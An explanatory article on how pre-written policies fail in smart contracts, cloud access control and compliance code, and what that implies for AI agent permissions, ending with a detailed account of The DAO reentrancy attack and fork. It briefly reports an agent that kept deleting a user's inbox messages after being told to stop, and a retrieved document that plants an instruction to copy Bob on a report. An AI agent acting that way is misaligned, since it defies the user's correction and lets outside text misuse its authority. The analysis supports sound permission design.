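# Failures of pre-specified executable policy in smart contracts and access control, and what they imply for AI agent permissions

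## What an executable policy is and how it can fail

An executable policy is a rule that someone writes in advance and a machine then applies and enforces without human approval. For example, a cash machine enforces a daily withdrawal limit whatever the customer's reason for wanting more. Organisations use such rules to move money on blockchains, to control who may read which file in a cloud account, and to test whether a computer system meets a legal requirement. The rules take little effort to apply and produce the same answer to the same request at any hour, but the people who write them must make all the judgements beforehand, about requests they have not yet seen.

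Many of these rules have failed in public, and their failures are relevant to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions and software tools to carry them out. Agents send mail, buy goods and delete files on people's behalf. Whoever deploys one must decide whether to set its permissions in advance or have a person judge each action as it comes up. The older failures are evidence on that choice, although they come from systems that differ from agents in several respects.

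### Three forms

A smart contract is a program that holds assets and moves them when someone satisfies its conditions. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger of which many computers keep identical copies. The Ethereum project's *Introduction to smart contracts* compares a smart contract to a vending machine and gives a simple example that starts with 100 cupcakes to sell. When a buyer calls its purchase function, the code checks that the buyer has sent at least one ether (Ethereum's currency) per cupcake and that enough cupcakes remain. If so, the contract moves the cupcakes from its own balance to the buyer's. No shopkeeper takes part, and nobody can undo a purchase or, by default, delete the contract.

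An access policy, also called an identity and access management (IAM) policy, states in machine-readable form which identity may take which action on which resource, sometimes under a condition such as the time of day. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, refuses every request that no policy allows, except those from the account's root user. An explicit denial in a policy also overrides any permission. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* illustrates both rules with a two-statement policy that allows actions whose names begin with "Get" or "List" and denies actions whose names end in "Report". A request to create a new policy fails because nothing allows it. A request for an access report fails because it is explicitly denied, and it would still fail if someone later added a policy allowing it.

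Compliance as code means rewriting a legal or security requirement as a test or calculation that software runs. For example, a check for the requirement to encrypt stored files reads the settings of each storage bucket (a container for files in the cloud) and fails any bucket with encryption switched off. *Understanding Everything as Code* (Wei, Madhavji and Steinbacher, 2025) reviewed 42 scientific papers and 86 industry documents and found no universally accepted definition of the term. Some writers use it only for putting requirements into a machine-readable format. *Charting the Course for NIST OSCAL* (Iorga and Nguyen, 2025) uses it this way for a format from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that is meant to replace paper assessments. Others include enforcement, repair and reporting. Only a check that blocks something is an executable policy in the full sense,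 though a check that only reports still determines what counts as compliant with no person involved.

### One request, step by step

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) presents a language for access policies and explains it with TinyTodo, an imaginary to-do list application governed by five policies.

| Policy | Effect | Identity | Action | Resource | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
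| 0 | permit | any user | create a list; see one's own lists | the application | none |
| 1 | permit | any user | any | any | the resource is a list that the user owns |
| 2 | permit | admin team | any | anything in the application | none |
| 3 | permit | any user | read a list | any | the user is among the list's readers or editors |
| 4 | forbid | intern team | create a list | the application | none |

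Aaron, an intern, tries to create a list. His request has an identity (Aaron), an action (create a list) and a resource (the application), and the engine compares it with the policies. Policy 0 matches and permits the request. Policy 1 does not apply because the resource is the application, not a list. Policy 2 covers only admins, and Policy 3 covers only reading. Policy 4 matches and forbids the request. A forbid always overrides a permit, so the engine refuses the request regardless of the order in which it checks the policies.

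Suppose another user, Andrew, has shared a list with the intern team as readers. Aaron can now read it because Policy 3 permits that and no policy forbids it. If he tries to mark one of Andrew's tasks as complete, the engine denies the request by default because no policy permits it, even though none forbids it.

Suppose the person writing Policy 4 selects the wrong action, "see one's own lists" instead of "create a list". When Aaron asks again to create a list, Policy 0 permits it, Policy 4 no longer matches, and the engine allows the request. The policy writer still believes that interns cannot create lists. The only outward symptom is that interns can no longer see their own lists, so they will probably complain about that instead. Cedar's validator, which checks policies against a description of the application's users, actions and resources, should not detect the error, because both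 actions exist and both apply to the application.

Cutler and colleagues describe a similar mistake, in which a rewrite that merges the interns' restriction into Policy 0 also stops interns from seeing their own lists. Their analysis tool catches it by translating the old and new policies into logical formulas and searching for a request for which the two give different results. This works well for a rewrite but helps less with a first draft, when there is no correct written version to compare against.

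Policies in real cloud accounts are harder to read than TinyTodo's because several documents can apply to one request. According to AWS (2025), the enforcement code first checks every applicable policy for a denial and rejects the request if it finds one. It then checks organisation-wide policies, policies on the resource, policies on the identity, and further limits on the identity or session. Within one account, a permission on the resource can sometimes allow a request even if the identity's own policy doesn't. An administrator who read only the identity's policy would wrongly conclude that the request would be refused. Small edits can also affect many users, because the identity field in an AWS policy accepts a bare asterisk, which matches everyone.

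### Five ways of failing

A specification is an exact statement of what a program or rule is supposed to do. In Aaron's case, it was "interns cannot create lists". The policy did not match it, so the failure was a *coding error*, in which the code does not carry out the intended rule. Cutler and colleagues note that a programmer who writes access checks by hand can easily drop a "not" or nest two conditions wrongly, and they attribute four of the 25 leading software security weaknesses of 2023 to such mistakes.

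Coding errors can also arise between components that each work correctly. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The written policy records the content and the recipient. The system then issues the agent a credential that says only "may send mail". The mail service checks the credential, finds it genuine, and would deliver a message to Bob just as readily. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement that this system breaks as

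α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

where P is the approved policy, M(P) the credentials and checks that implement it, and E the effects that those controls let through. The function α translates the effects into the policy's own vocabulary, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy allows. Everything that gets through must lie inside what the policy allows. An implementation that blocks too much satisfies the condition, at the cost of useful work.

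The formula takes P as given, so if P is mistaken, a perfect implementation enforces the mistake. This failure is a *wrong rule*. The toy cupcake contract has two examples. Its code follows the stated logic of money in, snack out, but a buyer who sends five ether for one cupcake gets no change, and the owner has no function for withdrawing the money. These omissions are harmless in a teaching example but would be expensive in a live contract. A rule can also be right for most people and wrong for some. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) considers a product-wide rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule obstructs a traveller who books through a specialist agency, and it lets the agent share the passport number of a traveller who never wants it shared. In law, the gap between rule and code is partly deliberate. *Legal Requirements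 Translation from Law* (2025) turns legal provisions into Python programs and presents the result as a structured abstraction of the text, not a full equivalent.

Distinguishing a coding error from a wrong rule requires a specification to compare the code with. If nobody wrote one down, each party to a dispute can supply its own, and whether the code or the rule was wrong becomes part of the dispute.

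A rule that was suitable when written may also become unsuitable because of *changed conditions*. This is a particular difficulty for smart contracts, which cannot observe events outside the blockchain and rely on services called oracles to supply that data. Access policies can become outdated too. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that begins forwarding data to an outside company while its name and inputs stay the same, so an old permission now allows a disclosure nobody considered.

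*Misplaced authority* occurs when a rule works as intended but the wrong party can use it. For example, a system cannot distinguish a thief with a stolen key from the key's owner. One defence is a multi-signature wallet, an account that moves funds only when a set number of people have signed. If four of seven signatures are required, the group can lose three keys and still access its money. Another defence is *least privilege*, which NIST defines as the principle that a system should restrict access privileges to "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks". An excess permission, one that an identity holds but does not need for its task, does no damage while its holder behaves well, but it increases the damage if someone else takes control of the identity. With agents, someone can gain use of another party's authority through plain text. If an agent retrieves a document containing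 a request to copy Bob on the report, and the agent complies, the document's writer has in effect used the agent's permission to send.

The fifth way of failing, *late correction*, follows one of the others, when people know about the error but cannot fix it in time. To fix it, they need override power, the ability of designated people to stop, reverse or change a policy after it has started to run. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) classifies override powers on blockchains by scope, from a whole network down to a single account, and by who can trigger them: a fixed set of keyholders, a delegated council, or a full vote. A few keyholders can act quickly, but users have to trust their discretion. A vote has more legitimacy but may finish after the money is gone. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026), a study of organisations that run themselves through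 smart contracts and members' votes, reaches the same view of collective decisions and adds that broad emergency powers with weak procedures are themselves a governance risk. Some designs include a time lock, which delays a change after it is approved so that users have warning if it is a bad one, but this also delays good changes.

The power to override a policy makes late correction easier but misplaced authority worse, since an attacker who captures the override gains more than one who captures an ordinary account. Supposedly unchangeable systems have often accepted this tradeoff. After the 2016 theft from The DAO, an investment fund, the Ethereum community changed the blockchain. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchain networks in which 16 had working functions for freezing funds and another 19 could add them with fairly minor changes.

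### A person, or a model, judging each action

The main alternative to a fixed rule is runtime approval, in which a person approves or rejects a particular action when an agent proposes it. The person sees the actual recipient, amount or file, which someone writing a rule in advance could only imagine. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) contrasts runtime approval with standing rules, in which a user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for a whole class of actions. Overreach means an action by the agent that goes beyond the task it was given. "Allow" and "never" decide every action in the class beforehand and are small executable policies. As Yan points out, "ask" leaves each action for the user to approve or reject at runtime.

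A third option is automated review, in which a model decides whether to let each action proceed or refer it to a person. The model can consider context, as a person would, and it does not tire. But nobody has written down the rule it applies, so nobody can inspect that rule in advance, and the model may judge two similar actions differently. Current products mix the three methods. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents and found that the agents tended either to ask the user often or to leave the decision to a reviewing model that the user had little ability to see or control.

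A written instruction to the agent is none of these methods. Yan opens with a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text for the model to interpret, and no separate mechanism was in place to block the deletions. Her objection was also a late correction, because the agent had already started deleting messages.

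### Why agents raise the question

In conventional software, programmers fix the sequence of operations in code, so an administrator can list what a program will need and grant that. An AI agent instead gets a goal from a user and works out the steps, often revising them as results come in. It commonly acts with permissions inherited from the user or a service account, which cover far more than the task requires. For example, a user who wants an agent to send one message may give it access to an entire mailbox.

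Least privilege becomes harder to apply under these conditions because the minimum access depends on the plan. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways an agent could prepare the same report. The agent can process approved records locally, or it can fetch a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need all of its permissions, so a reviewer who sees only that plan would find no excess, even though the task doesn't need the extra access.

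Limiting each agent also does not limit the job as a whole. In another of their examples, a user authorises the purchase of one item, and the agent passes the work to two helpers, each with permission to buy one. The user can end up with two items even though both helpers follow their rule. A single agent can also buy two if its first order times out and it tries again without knowing whether that order went through. Revoking its permission before the retry prevents a second order but does not cancel the first if the shop has already received it.

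## What theory says about rules fixed in advance

Computer scientists have studied what a machine can check or enforce once someone has written a rule, so their work applies mostly to coding errors. Research in law and economics applies mostly to wrong rules and changed conditions, because it examines how good a rule can be when its writers do not know which cases will come up.

### Whether a right can leak

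Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether a file's owner can find out, before sharing it, who might end up with access. They modelled permissions as a table, the access matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or a running program) and a column for each object (a file or another subject). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Subjects can change the table only through a fixed set of commands. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then performs a short series of basic operations, which add or remove a right or create or destroy a subject or object.

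In one of their examples, Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and gives Joe the right to execute Code and to read Data.

| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

A right leaks when a command enters it in a cell that did not hold it before. Sam can obviously leak rights to his own files, so a useful test leaves out the people the owner trusts and asks what everyone else could do. In this case the answer is easy to work out by hand. Only a file's owner can confer rights to it and no command transfers ownership, so Joe cannot give anyone else the right to read Data. (He could copy its contents into a file of his own, but the table records rights and not information.)

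Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can answer this question for every system. Their proof uses Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. Mathematicians already knew that no program can decide, for every such machine, whether it will reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues represented each cell of the tape as a subject and the cell's symbol as a right that the subject holds over itself. Another right marks the machine's position and current state. Each move of the machine corresponds to a command that checks a few rights and changes a few. The right that stands for the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, so a procedure that could answer every question about leaks could also decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

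The theorem still allows a proof that a particular system is free of leaks, as with Sam and Joe. Harrison and colleagues also gave an algorithm for systems in which every command performs only one basic operation, though they admitted that such systems are unrealistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. If no command can create anything, the question becomes decidable, but the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the table. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected two errors in the paper, one of them in the proof of how hard the one-operation case is, but the main theorem stands.

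Other restrictions give mixed results. According to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of lecture notes from Purdue University, the question remains undecidable even in monotonic systems, where commands can add rights but never remove them. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, describes a specific system, presented by Jones, Lipton and Snyder in 1976, for which a computer can find the answer in time proportional to the system's size. Whether the question can be answered therefore depends partly on how the permission system is designed. A platform on which AI agents can start helper agents and pass credentials to them has commands that both create subjects and confer rights, so its designer should not assume that a general leak checker is available.

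### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies mechanisms that watch a program run and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most access checks in operating systems work this way. Such a monitor has a record of the program's steps so far and access to the next one, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

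Schneider derived three conditions that a rule must meet before a monitor of this kind can enforce it. The rule must judge each run of the program separately, without comparing it with other possible runs. Later steps must not be able to repair a violation. If p(τ) means that the run so far, τ, satisfies the rule, then

not p(τ) ⇒ not p(τσ), for every continuation σ.

Finally, any run that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet all three conditions have the form "this never happens", and computer scientists call them safety properties.

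One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor has two states. It starts in "no file read", in which it allows everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to "file read", in which it allows everything except sending. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor halts the program.

A rule that every paying customer must receive a service does not have this form. A monitor can stop a seller who has taken payment from doing anything other than serving the customer. But if the seller does nothing, the rule is never definitely violated, because the service could still come later. A deadline makes the violation definite, but the monitor still can't prevent it, because it can't stop the clock or make the seller act. A designer can instead have a smart contract hold the payment and enforce the rule "the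 seller never receives the money before delivery". This protects the buyer's money but does not produce the service, and someone still has to report whether the service was delivered.

Secrecy is also outside the class of policies a monitor can enforce. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only one run. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, but this also blocks harmless messages. Designers can always choose a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce, though in the extreme case that rule forbids everything.

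Schneider's result applies only to monitors that watch a program and halt it. It does not cover tools that analyse or rewrite a program before it runs, and a monitor that can insert or suppress actions can enforce some more rules. The result also assumes that the rule's definitions are complete. The ban on sending works only if "send" covers every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some of them may be hard to find. For an AI agent, the main consequence is that a permission can stop it from writing to Bob but cannot make it finish the job or do it well.

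### What a proof about a policy covers

Designers of policy languages can avoid undecidable questions by making the language less expressive. Cedar has no general loops and its policies have no side effects, so a tool can translate any policy into a logical formula that a solver program can, in principle, always settle. Cutler and colleagues report that this analysis takes 75.1 milliseconds on average. It covers every possible request and every possible state of the application's data, including, in TinyTodo, the case in which Andrew shares a list with the interns. Zelkova, an earlier tool that AWS uses to analyze its cloud access policies, also relies on a solver.

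These proofs are consistent with the 1976 theorem because they concern a fixed set of policies, whereas Harrison and colleagues asked what could happen as commands change the permissions. A proof about today's policies may no longer hold after an administrator adds another. *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (2026) argues that analysts should also ask whether a policy's structure guarantees a property no matter how people later develop the policy.

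The tools themselves can contain mistakes. Torlak (2026) warns in *SymCert* that a subtle error in the translation into logic can silently invalidate an analysis and is hard to catch through testing alone. Cedar's developers therefore prove each analysis correct in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks. In a 2024 talk, Torlak reported that they had found six bugs when attempted proofs failed and another 26 by comparing the production software with its formal specification on random inputs.

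AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* (2025) shows what a correct proof covers, using the example of a photo-sharing application. The application has a single policy, which AWS describes as letting users view or comment on photos they own and on public PNG or JPEG files. A developer splits it into three policies to make it easier to read. The first lets owners view and comment on their photos, the second lets everyone do so with image files, and the third forbids access to private files. The analysis tool reports that the new set allows less than the original policy, because the ban on private files also applies to their owners. The developer turns the ban into an exception to the policy on image files, and the tool proves that the revised set is equivalent to the original policy.

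The proof covers every request, but it only compares the new version with the old one. The original policy recognises images by file names ending in ".png" or ".jpg", so it misses the many JPEG files whose names end in ".jpeg".

| Request | Original policy | First rewrite | Corrected rewrite | AWS's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner views own private photo | allow | refuse | allow | allow |
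| Another user views public beach.jpg | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| Another user views private beach.jpg | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Another user views public beach.jpeg | refuse | refuse | refuse | allow |

In the last row, the original and corrected policies agree with each other but not with the description. The equivalence proof is still correct, because it shows only that the rewrite changed nothing. To find the error, someone would have to write down a separate property, such as "any user can view any public JPEG file", and realise that the file name is a poor test of it.

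In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) tried to make people's intentions explicit before a language model writes a policy. In one of their examples, a musician shares an album and states that band members may download its tracks. If the application's vocabulary gives each user a role such as "band member", the resulting policy lets a member of any band download the album. Every later check uses the same vocabulary, so none can detect the mistake, and a reviewer has to catch it at the start. Their system asks a reviewer (a person or a model) to approve each small piece of the requirements, then checks the finished policy against the approved pieces. On 200 test cases with independently prepared reference policies, its policy matched the reference in 178, compared with 132 when the same model wrote policies directly. A policy can therefore still come out wrong despite review and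 formal checks.

Vatsa and colleagues also explain why automated bug-hunting helps less here than elsewhere. Some memory errors crash the program, so a tool can recognise them without knowing what the program is for. But "user A can read user B's record" is an error only if someone did not want it. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents. After a purchase, a system can confirm whether the agent stayed within its budget, but it has no comparable way to check whether the purchase was what the user intended. The paper therefore objects to the term "verified intent" and recommends reporting an estimate with a confidence level.

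### Open texture, and the cost of deciding early

Writing down the intended property is itself difficult, for reasons the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart set out in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In his example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly applies to an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it applies to a child's electric toy car. Hart said that general rules have an "open texture", meaning that they have plain cases but also borderline cases that the wording does not settle.

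Hart traced the problem to two limits on the people who write rules, so more careful drafting helps only up to a point. They cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and their aims are partly unsettled. Until someone turns up with a toy car, they have not decided how much quiet in the park they would give up for children's enjoyment. A programmer can remove doubt about the word "vehicle" by defining it as anything with a motor and wheels. The computer will then give a definite answer about the toy car or a motorised wheelchair, even though no one has weighed the interests at stake. Hart thought that most cases fall within the core and that people need rules they can apply without a fresh official decision each time, so his argument doesn't show that fixed rules usually fail.

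How much effort should go into settling cases in advance is partly a question of cost. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules, which lawmakers give their content before people act, from standards, which an adjudicator gives content afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Rules typically cost more to create, while standards typically cost more to interpret and apply. If a rule costs R to create and r per case to apply, and a standard costs S and s, then the rule is cheaper when the number of cases n satisfies

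n > (R − S) / (s − r).

Suppose a shop is deciding how to handle refunds (the figures are invented). A detailed rule costs $5,000 to write and $1 per case to apply. The instruction "refund the customer where fair" costs $500 to write and $10 of staff time per case to apply. The detailed rule costs $4,500 more to write but saves $9 per case, so it is cheaper overall above 500 cases.

| | Late parcels, 10,000 cases | Customer has died, 20 cases |
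|---|---|---|
| Rule | $5,000 + $10,000 = $15,000 | $5,000 + $20 = $5,020 |
| Standard | $500 + $100,000 = $100,500 | $500 + $200 = $700 |

Mistakes can change the result. If the rule gives the wrong answer in 2% more cases than staff would, and each mistake costs $50, the rule costs $1 more per case and the threshold rises to about 563 cases. If each mistake costs $500, the rule costs $11 per case, which is more than the standard at any volume. If a language model could apply the standard as well as staff do for $1.10 per case, the rule would need 45,000 cases to pay for itself, even if it made no mistakes. Automated review of agents' actions therefore weakens the economic argument for fixed rules, provided that the model's judgement is good enough.

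Kaplow adds that the choice between rules and standards affects how people behave. If they can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content they'll learn only after they have acted. Kaplow also separates when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. Critics' common complaint that rules cover too much or too little may come from comparing a simple rule with a standard that an adjudicator applies in a detailed way. A more detailed rule would fit better but would take more work to draft.

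### Who decides when the contract is silent

Economists call the same problem incomplete contracting. A complete contract would specify the consequences of every action in every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) reviews why such contracts are routinely impossible. The parties may fail to imagine a circumstance, may find it too expensive to negotiate over, or may be unable to prove to a court that it occurred. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, though it looks complete, because it does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

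Parties can also leave gaps in a contract deliberately. Wall (2016), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, takes an example from the economists Maija Halonen-Akatwijuka and Oliver Hart. A parent hires a nanny for weekdays at $15 an hour and considers adding a rate of $30 for late evenings. If the parent later needs help on a weekend, the nanny may regard $30 as the agreed rate for extra work while the parent thinks $15 is fair. Leaving overtime out of the contract and negotiating it when the need arises may cause less conflict.

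An incomplete contract therefore needs someone to decide the cases it leaves open. The parties can renegotiate, a court can supply the missing term, or one party can be given the right to decide. According to a standard result in economics, that right should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract's terms have more effect on the value the two produce together. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, which distinguishes the formal right to decide from the practical ability to do so. A person who must approve an agent's action but lacks the information to judge it has only the formal right.

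Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this theory to the reward function, the formula an AI system uses to score outcomes. In their example, a robot earns rewards for moving boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward function does not cover vases. A human worker with a contract that pays only for moving boxes would walk around it. The worker expects other people to treat breaking the vase as a wrong, and a court might read a duty not to break it into the contract. An instruction to disturb nothing would not solve the problem, because the boxes might hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will require AI systems that can predict what a community would consider wrongful. They offer this as a research programme and do not test it.

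Unlike a reward function, a permission limits what an agent may do without setting its goals. Permissions are incomplete for the same reasons reward functions are, but many access systems refuse by default in cases their writers left out. Refusing is usually the safer mistake when the action would delete or disclose something, but it is a serious one when the agent is carrying medical equipment.

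### Smart contracts and human agreement

Gaps are a more serious problem in smart contracts because the code always does something. Wall points out that a contract nobody can alter must determine, explicitly or by default, what happens in every possible event. Ordinary business contracts often leave room for negotiation. A loan agreement may let the bank demand immediate repayment if the borrower's finances deteriorate, a protection the borrower gives in return for a lower interest rate. In most cases the bank uses this right to open negotiations, so a program that automatically collected the whole debt would enforce the written term but defeat its usual purpose.

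Jeremy Sklaroff's *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (2017) identifies two kinds of flexibility that people lose when they put an agreement into code. The first is vague wording. Terms such as "commercially reasonable" make a contract less expensive to negotiate because the parties can leave details until they matter, whereas code requires them to define everything at the start. The second is the choice not to enforce a term. A buyer may overlook a delivery that is one day late to keep a good supplier, but a smart contract imposes the penalty unless the parties programmed an exception. Sklaroff argues that inflexibility adds costs, not that smart contracts are unworkable. The costs should be small for a simple, one-time exchange between strangers and large for a long relationship in changing conditions.

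James Grimmelmann argues in *All Smart Contracts Are Ambiguous* (2019) that the meaning of code depends on social agreement. A program has meaning only in relation to a programming language, and the language means what its programmers and users agree it means. A blockchain also depends on agreement, because the people who run the computers must agree on which software and which version of the ledger to use. Such agreement can break down, as it did after the theft from The DAO. Most of the Ethereum community adopted a changed ledger and a minority kept the original, so the same contract had different outcomes on the two.

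This argument shows that the certainty of code depends on people, but not that code is as uncertain as ordinary language. Blockchain users agree on the result of almost every transaction, while far fewer people would agree on what counts as "reasonable". The ambiguity matters mainly in rare disputes over large sums, when enough people have a reason to contest the result. Wall worries that community members may vote in those disputes according to their own financial interests. Parties to ordinary contracts, by contrast, usually choose a court with no stake in the outcome.

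### The case for fixed rules

None of these arguments shows that human judgement does better overall. The clearest advantage of fixed rules over a person deciding case by case is predictability. Given the same request, data and policies, Cedar always returns the same decision, so people who depend on that decision can plan around it. An auditor can also test the policy against every possible request before anyone relies on it, which nobody can do with an official's future decisions.

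A fixed rule also treats people equally in one sense, since it cannot favour a friend or penalise someone for a characteristic that does not appear in its conditions. This protection is limited to what the rule measures. In the photo-sharing example, the rule treats everyone's ".jpeg" files the same way but burdens only people whose cameras or software use that ending. An error in a rule affects every matching case until someone corrects it, whereas different officials tend to make different mistakes.

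Speed is another advantage. Cedar typically decides a request in less than 10 microseconds, so an application can check every action, including the many small ones that would be too expensive for people to review. It also checks the ten-thousandth request as thoroughly as the first. Wall compares smart contracts with automated credit scoring, which may in some circumstances lead to more bad loans than human assessment but still be worthwhile because it costs so much less. On this view, a fixed rule is worth using if it saves more than its additional errors cost. The comparison works best when each error is small and someone can correct it afterwards.

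Fixed rules also remove the official whom an applicant could bribe, threaten or wear down with repeated requests. Corruption remains possible, because someone writes the rule and someone may be able to override it. But an attacker has to influence those people rather than any one of the many officials who would otherwise decide cases. An organisation can also record each change to the rule and require several people to approve it.

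## Incident reports: smart contracts that could not be corrected in time

Errors in smart contracts are often large and hard to correct, because one contract can hold many people's money and its developers may be unable to change it. Investors in The DAO began to get their money back only after 33 days and a change to Ethereum itself. Compound needed more than a week to stop paying out rewards by mistake. Owners of frozen Parity wallets never recovered their money. Users of Tornado Cash learned in December 2026 that they could protect their money only by withdrawing it.

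### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund without a manager. Its creators at Slock.it, a German start-up, wanted investors to vote on which projects to fund and the code to do the rest. It raised more than $150 million in May 2016, according to Fortune (2016). The DAO's website explained how it was meant to work, but under the fund's terms, quoted by Wall, no explanation could "modify or add any additional obligations or guarantees" beyond those in the code.

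An investor who wanted to leave had to "split" from the fund, which moved her share into a new fund with the same code, called a child DAO. The split function paid out before it updated its record of what she owned. This order matters because a payment to a contract on Ethereum can run the recipient's code, which can call the split function again before the first call finishes. The second call reads the old record and pays again, a flaw known as reentrancy.

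Suppose ten members have each put 10 ether into a pool, and one of them is an attacker. The exit function checks the member's recorded share, pays it, and then sets the record to zero.

| Event | Attacker's recorded share | Ether in the pool | Ether paid to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| First call pays | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Second call, started from inside the first, pays | 10 | 80 | 20 |
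| Third to tenth calls pay | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| All ten calls finish and update the record | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The other nine members' records still add up to 90 ether, but the pool is empty. If the function had set the record to zero before paying, the second call would have paid nothing and the pool would have kept the 90 ether. The two versions contain the same instructions in a different order and give the same result whenever an honest member leaves, so a test that covered only honest members would miss the error.

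Several people had seen the danger before the attack. *Thoughts on The DAO Hack*, a post on the computer security blog Hacking Distributed, notes that the firm Least Authority had identified the problem in an audit of Ethereum. The blog had already called for a moratorium on the fund. According to CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016), a programmer pointed out "a terrible, terrible attack on wallet contracts" in early June, and a blog post spread the news to a developer community with a similar project. On 12 June Stephan Tual, one of The DAO's creators, wrote that the flaw did not put the fund at risk. Two days later CoinDesk described the vulnerability as reportedly fixed and called the episode the first real-world test of how The DAO solved problems. But correcting the source code does not change a contract that is already running, and the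 security company WithSecure (2016) recounts that the developers were still putting off the fix when the attack came.

On 17 June, an attacker took a few hours to move about 3.6 million ether, worth about $53 million and roughly a third of the fund, into a child DAO. The next day, someone claiming to be the attacker wrote in an open letter, quoted by Fortune, that they had found "the feature where splitting is rewarded with additional ether" and had "rightfully claimed" the money.

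A post on Hacking Distributed came close to agreeing. Nobody had written an independent specification of The DAO, and its code had hardly any comments, so there was no statement of intended behaviour to check the code against. The post adds that if the attacker had lost money through his own mistake, the developers would have kept it and told him that this was how programmed money worked.

This argument goes too far as an account of what people intended, because the contract recorded each investor's share, and that record would have little purpose if one investor could collect the same share ten times. The argument is more persuasive as a reading of the terms, which gave investors no other text to rely on. Defendants have since made similar arguments in court, including in the Mango Markets case.

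### The fork, and the chain that refused it

The investors could do little to protect their money. Anyone who split from the fund would end up in a child DAO with the same flaw, and the attacker could follow them there. According to Hacking Distributed, an investor who split would have to keep her money in the child DAO for 27 days, converting it back to ether would take another 34 days, and replacing the child DAO's code would take at least seven days. The developers had no easy way to update The DAO either. One account, which held a few million dollars, could not be moved to a new version at all.

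The same delays prevented the attacker from turning the money into spendable ether before the middle of August. In *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016), Ethereum co-founder Buterin described the attack on the day it happened and proposed a soft fork, a tightening of the network's rules. From a set block onward, computers on the network would reject any transaction that reduced the balance of The DAO or its children. This would not reverse any transactions, but it would freeze the money while people discussed how to return it. A week later, Szilágyi wrote in *DAO Wars* (2016) that many people wanted an immediate hard fork, a change after which old and new software no longer agree on the ledger, although its implications were still unclear.

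The soft fork was also flawed. Hacking Distributed's *Posts from June 2016* (2016) include a warning that it would expose Ethereum to denial of service, an attack that overwhelms a system with work. A computer had to run a transaction to find out whether it took money from The DAO. If it did, the whole transaction became invalid and the sender paid no fee, so anyone could have flooded the network with such transactions at no charge. The community had nearly adopted a second faulty rule in its hurry to contain the first, but it dropped the plan.

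The hard fork was the only remaining option. Under the plan in *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016), the new software would move all the ether in The DAO and its child DAOs to a recovery contract at block 1,920,000. Investors could then exchange every 100 DAO tokens for one ether through that contract. The fork would not reverse other people's transactions.

Wilcke wrote that no single body could make this decision, including the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports the network. But someone had to choose the default setting in Geth, the software his team maintained. The developers left that choice to carbonvote, an online poll that weighted each vote by the voter's ether. Wilcke published the announcement on 15 July, five days before the fork.

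Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that roughly 85% of miners (the operators who added blocks to the ledger) had followed the new rules. The fork moved about 12 million ether, more than three times what the attacker had taken, because volunteers had used the same flaw to withdraw the rest before the attacker could. By the time Buterin wrote, the recovery contract had paid investors about 4.5 million ether.

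A minority kept running the old software and called its chain Ethereum Classic. On that chain, the 3.6 million ether stayed where the attacker had put it. In a declaration of independence, the new community complained that the poll was unrepresentative and that the developers had called it unofficial until shortly before they relied on it. It adopted the principle "code is law", under which people may change the network to improve its technology but may never alter the ledger's history. The programmer Todd had earlier raised a related objection in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, arguing that the attacker had exploited an application running on Ethereum and that Ethereum itself had worked.

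Supporters of the fork could answer that the ledger exists to serve its users, most of whom preferred the repaired version.

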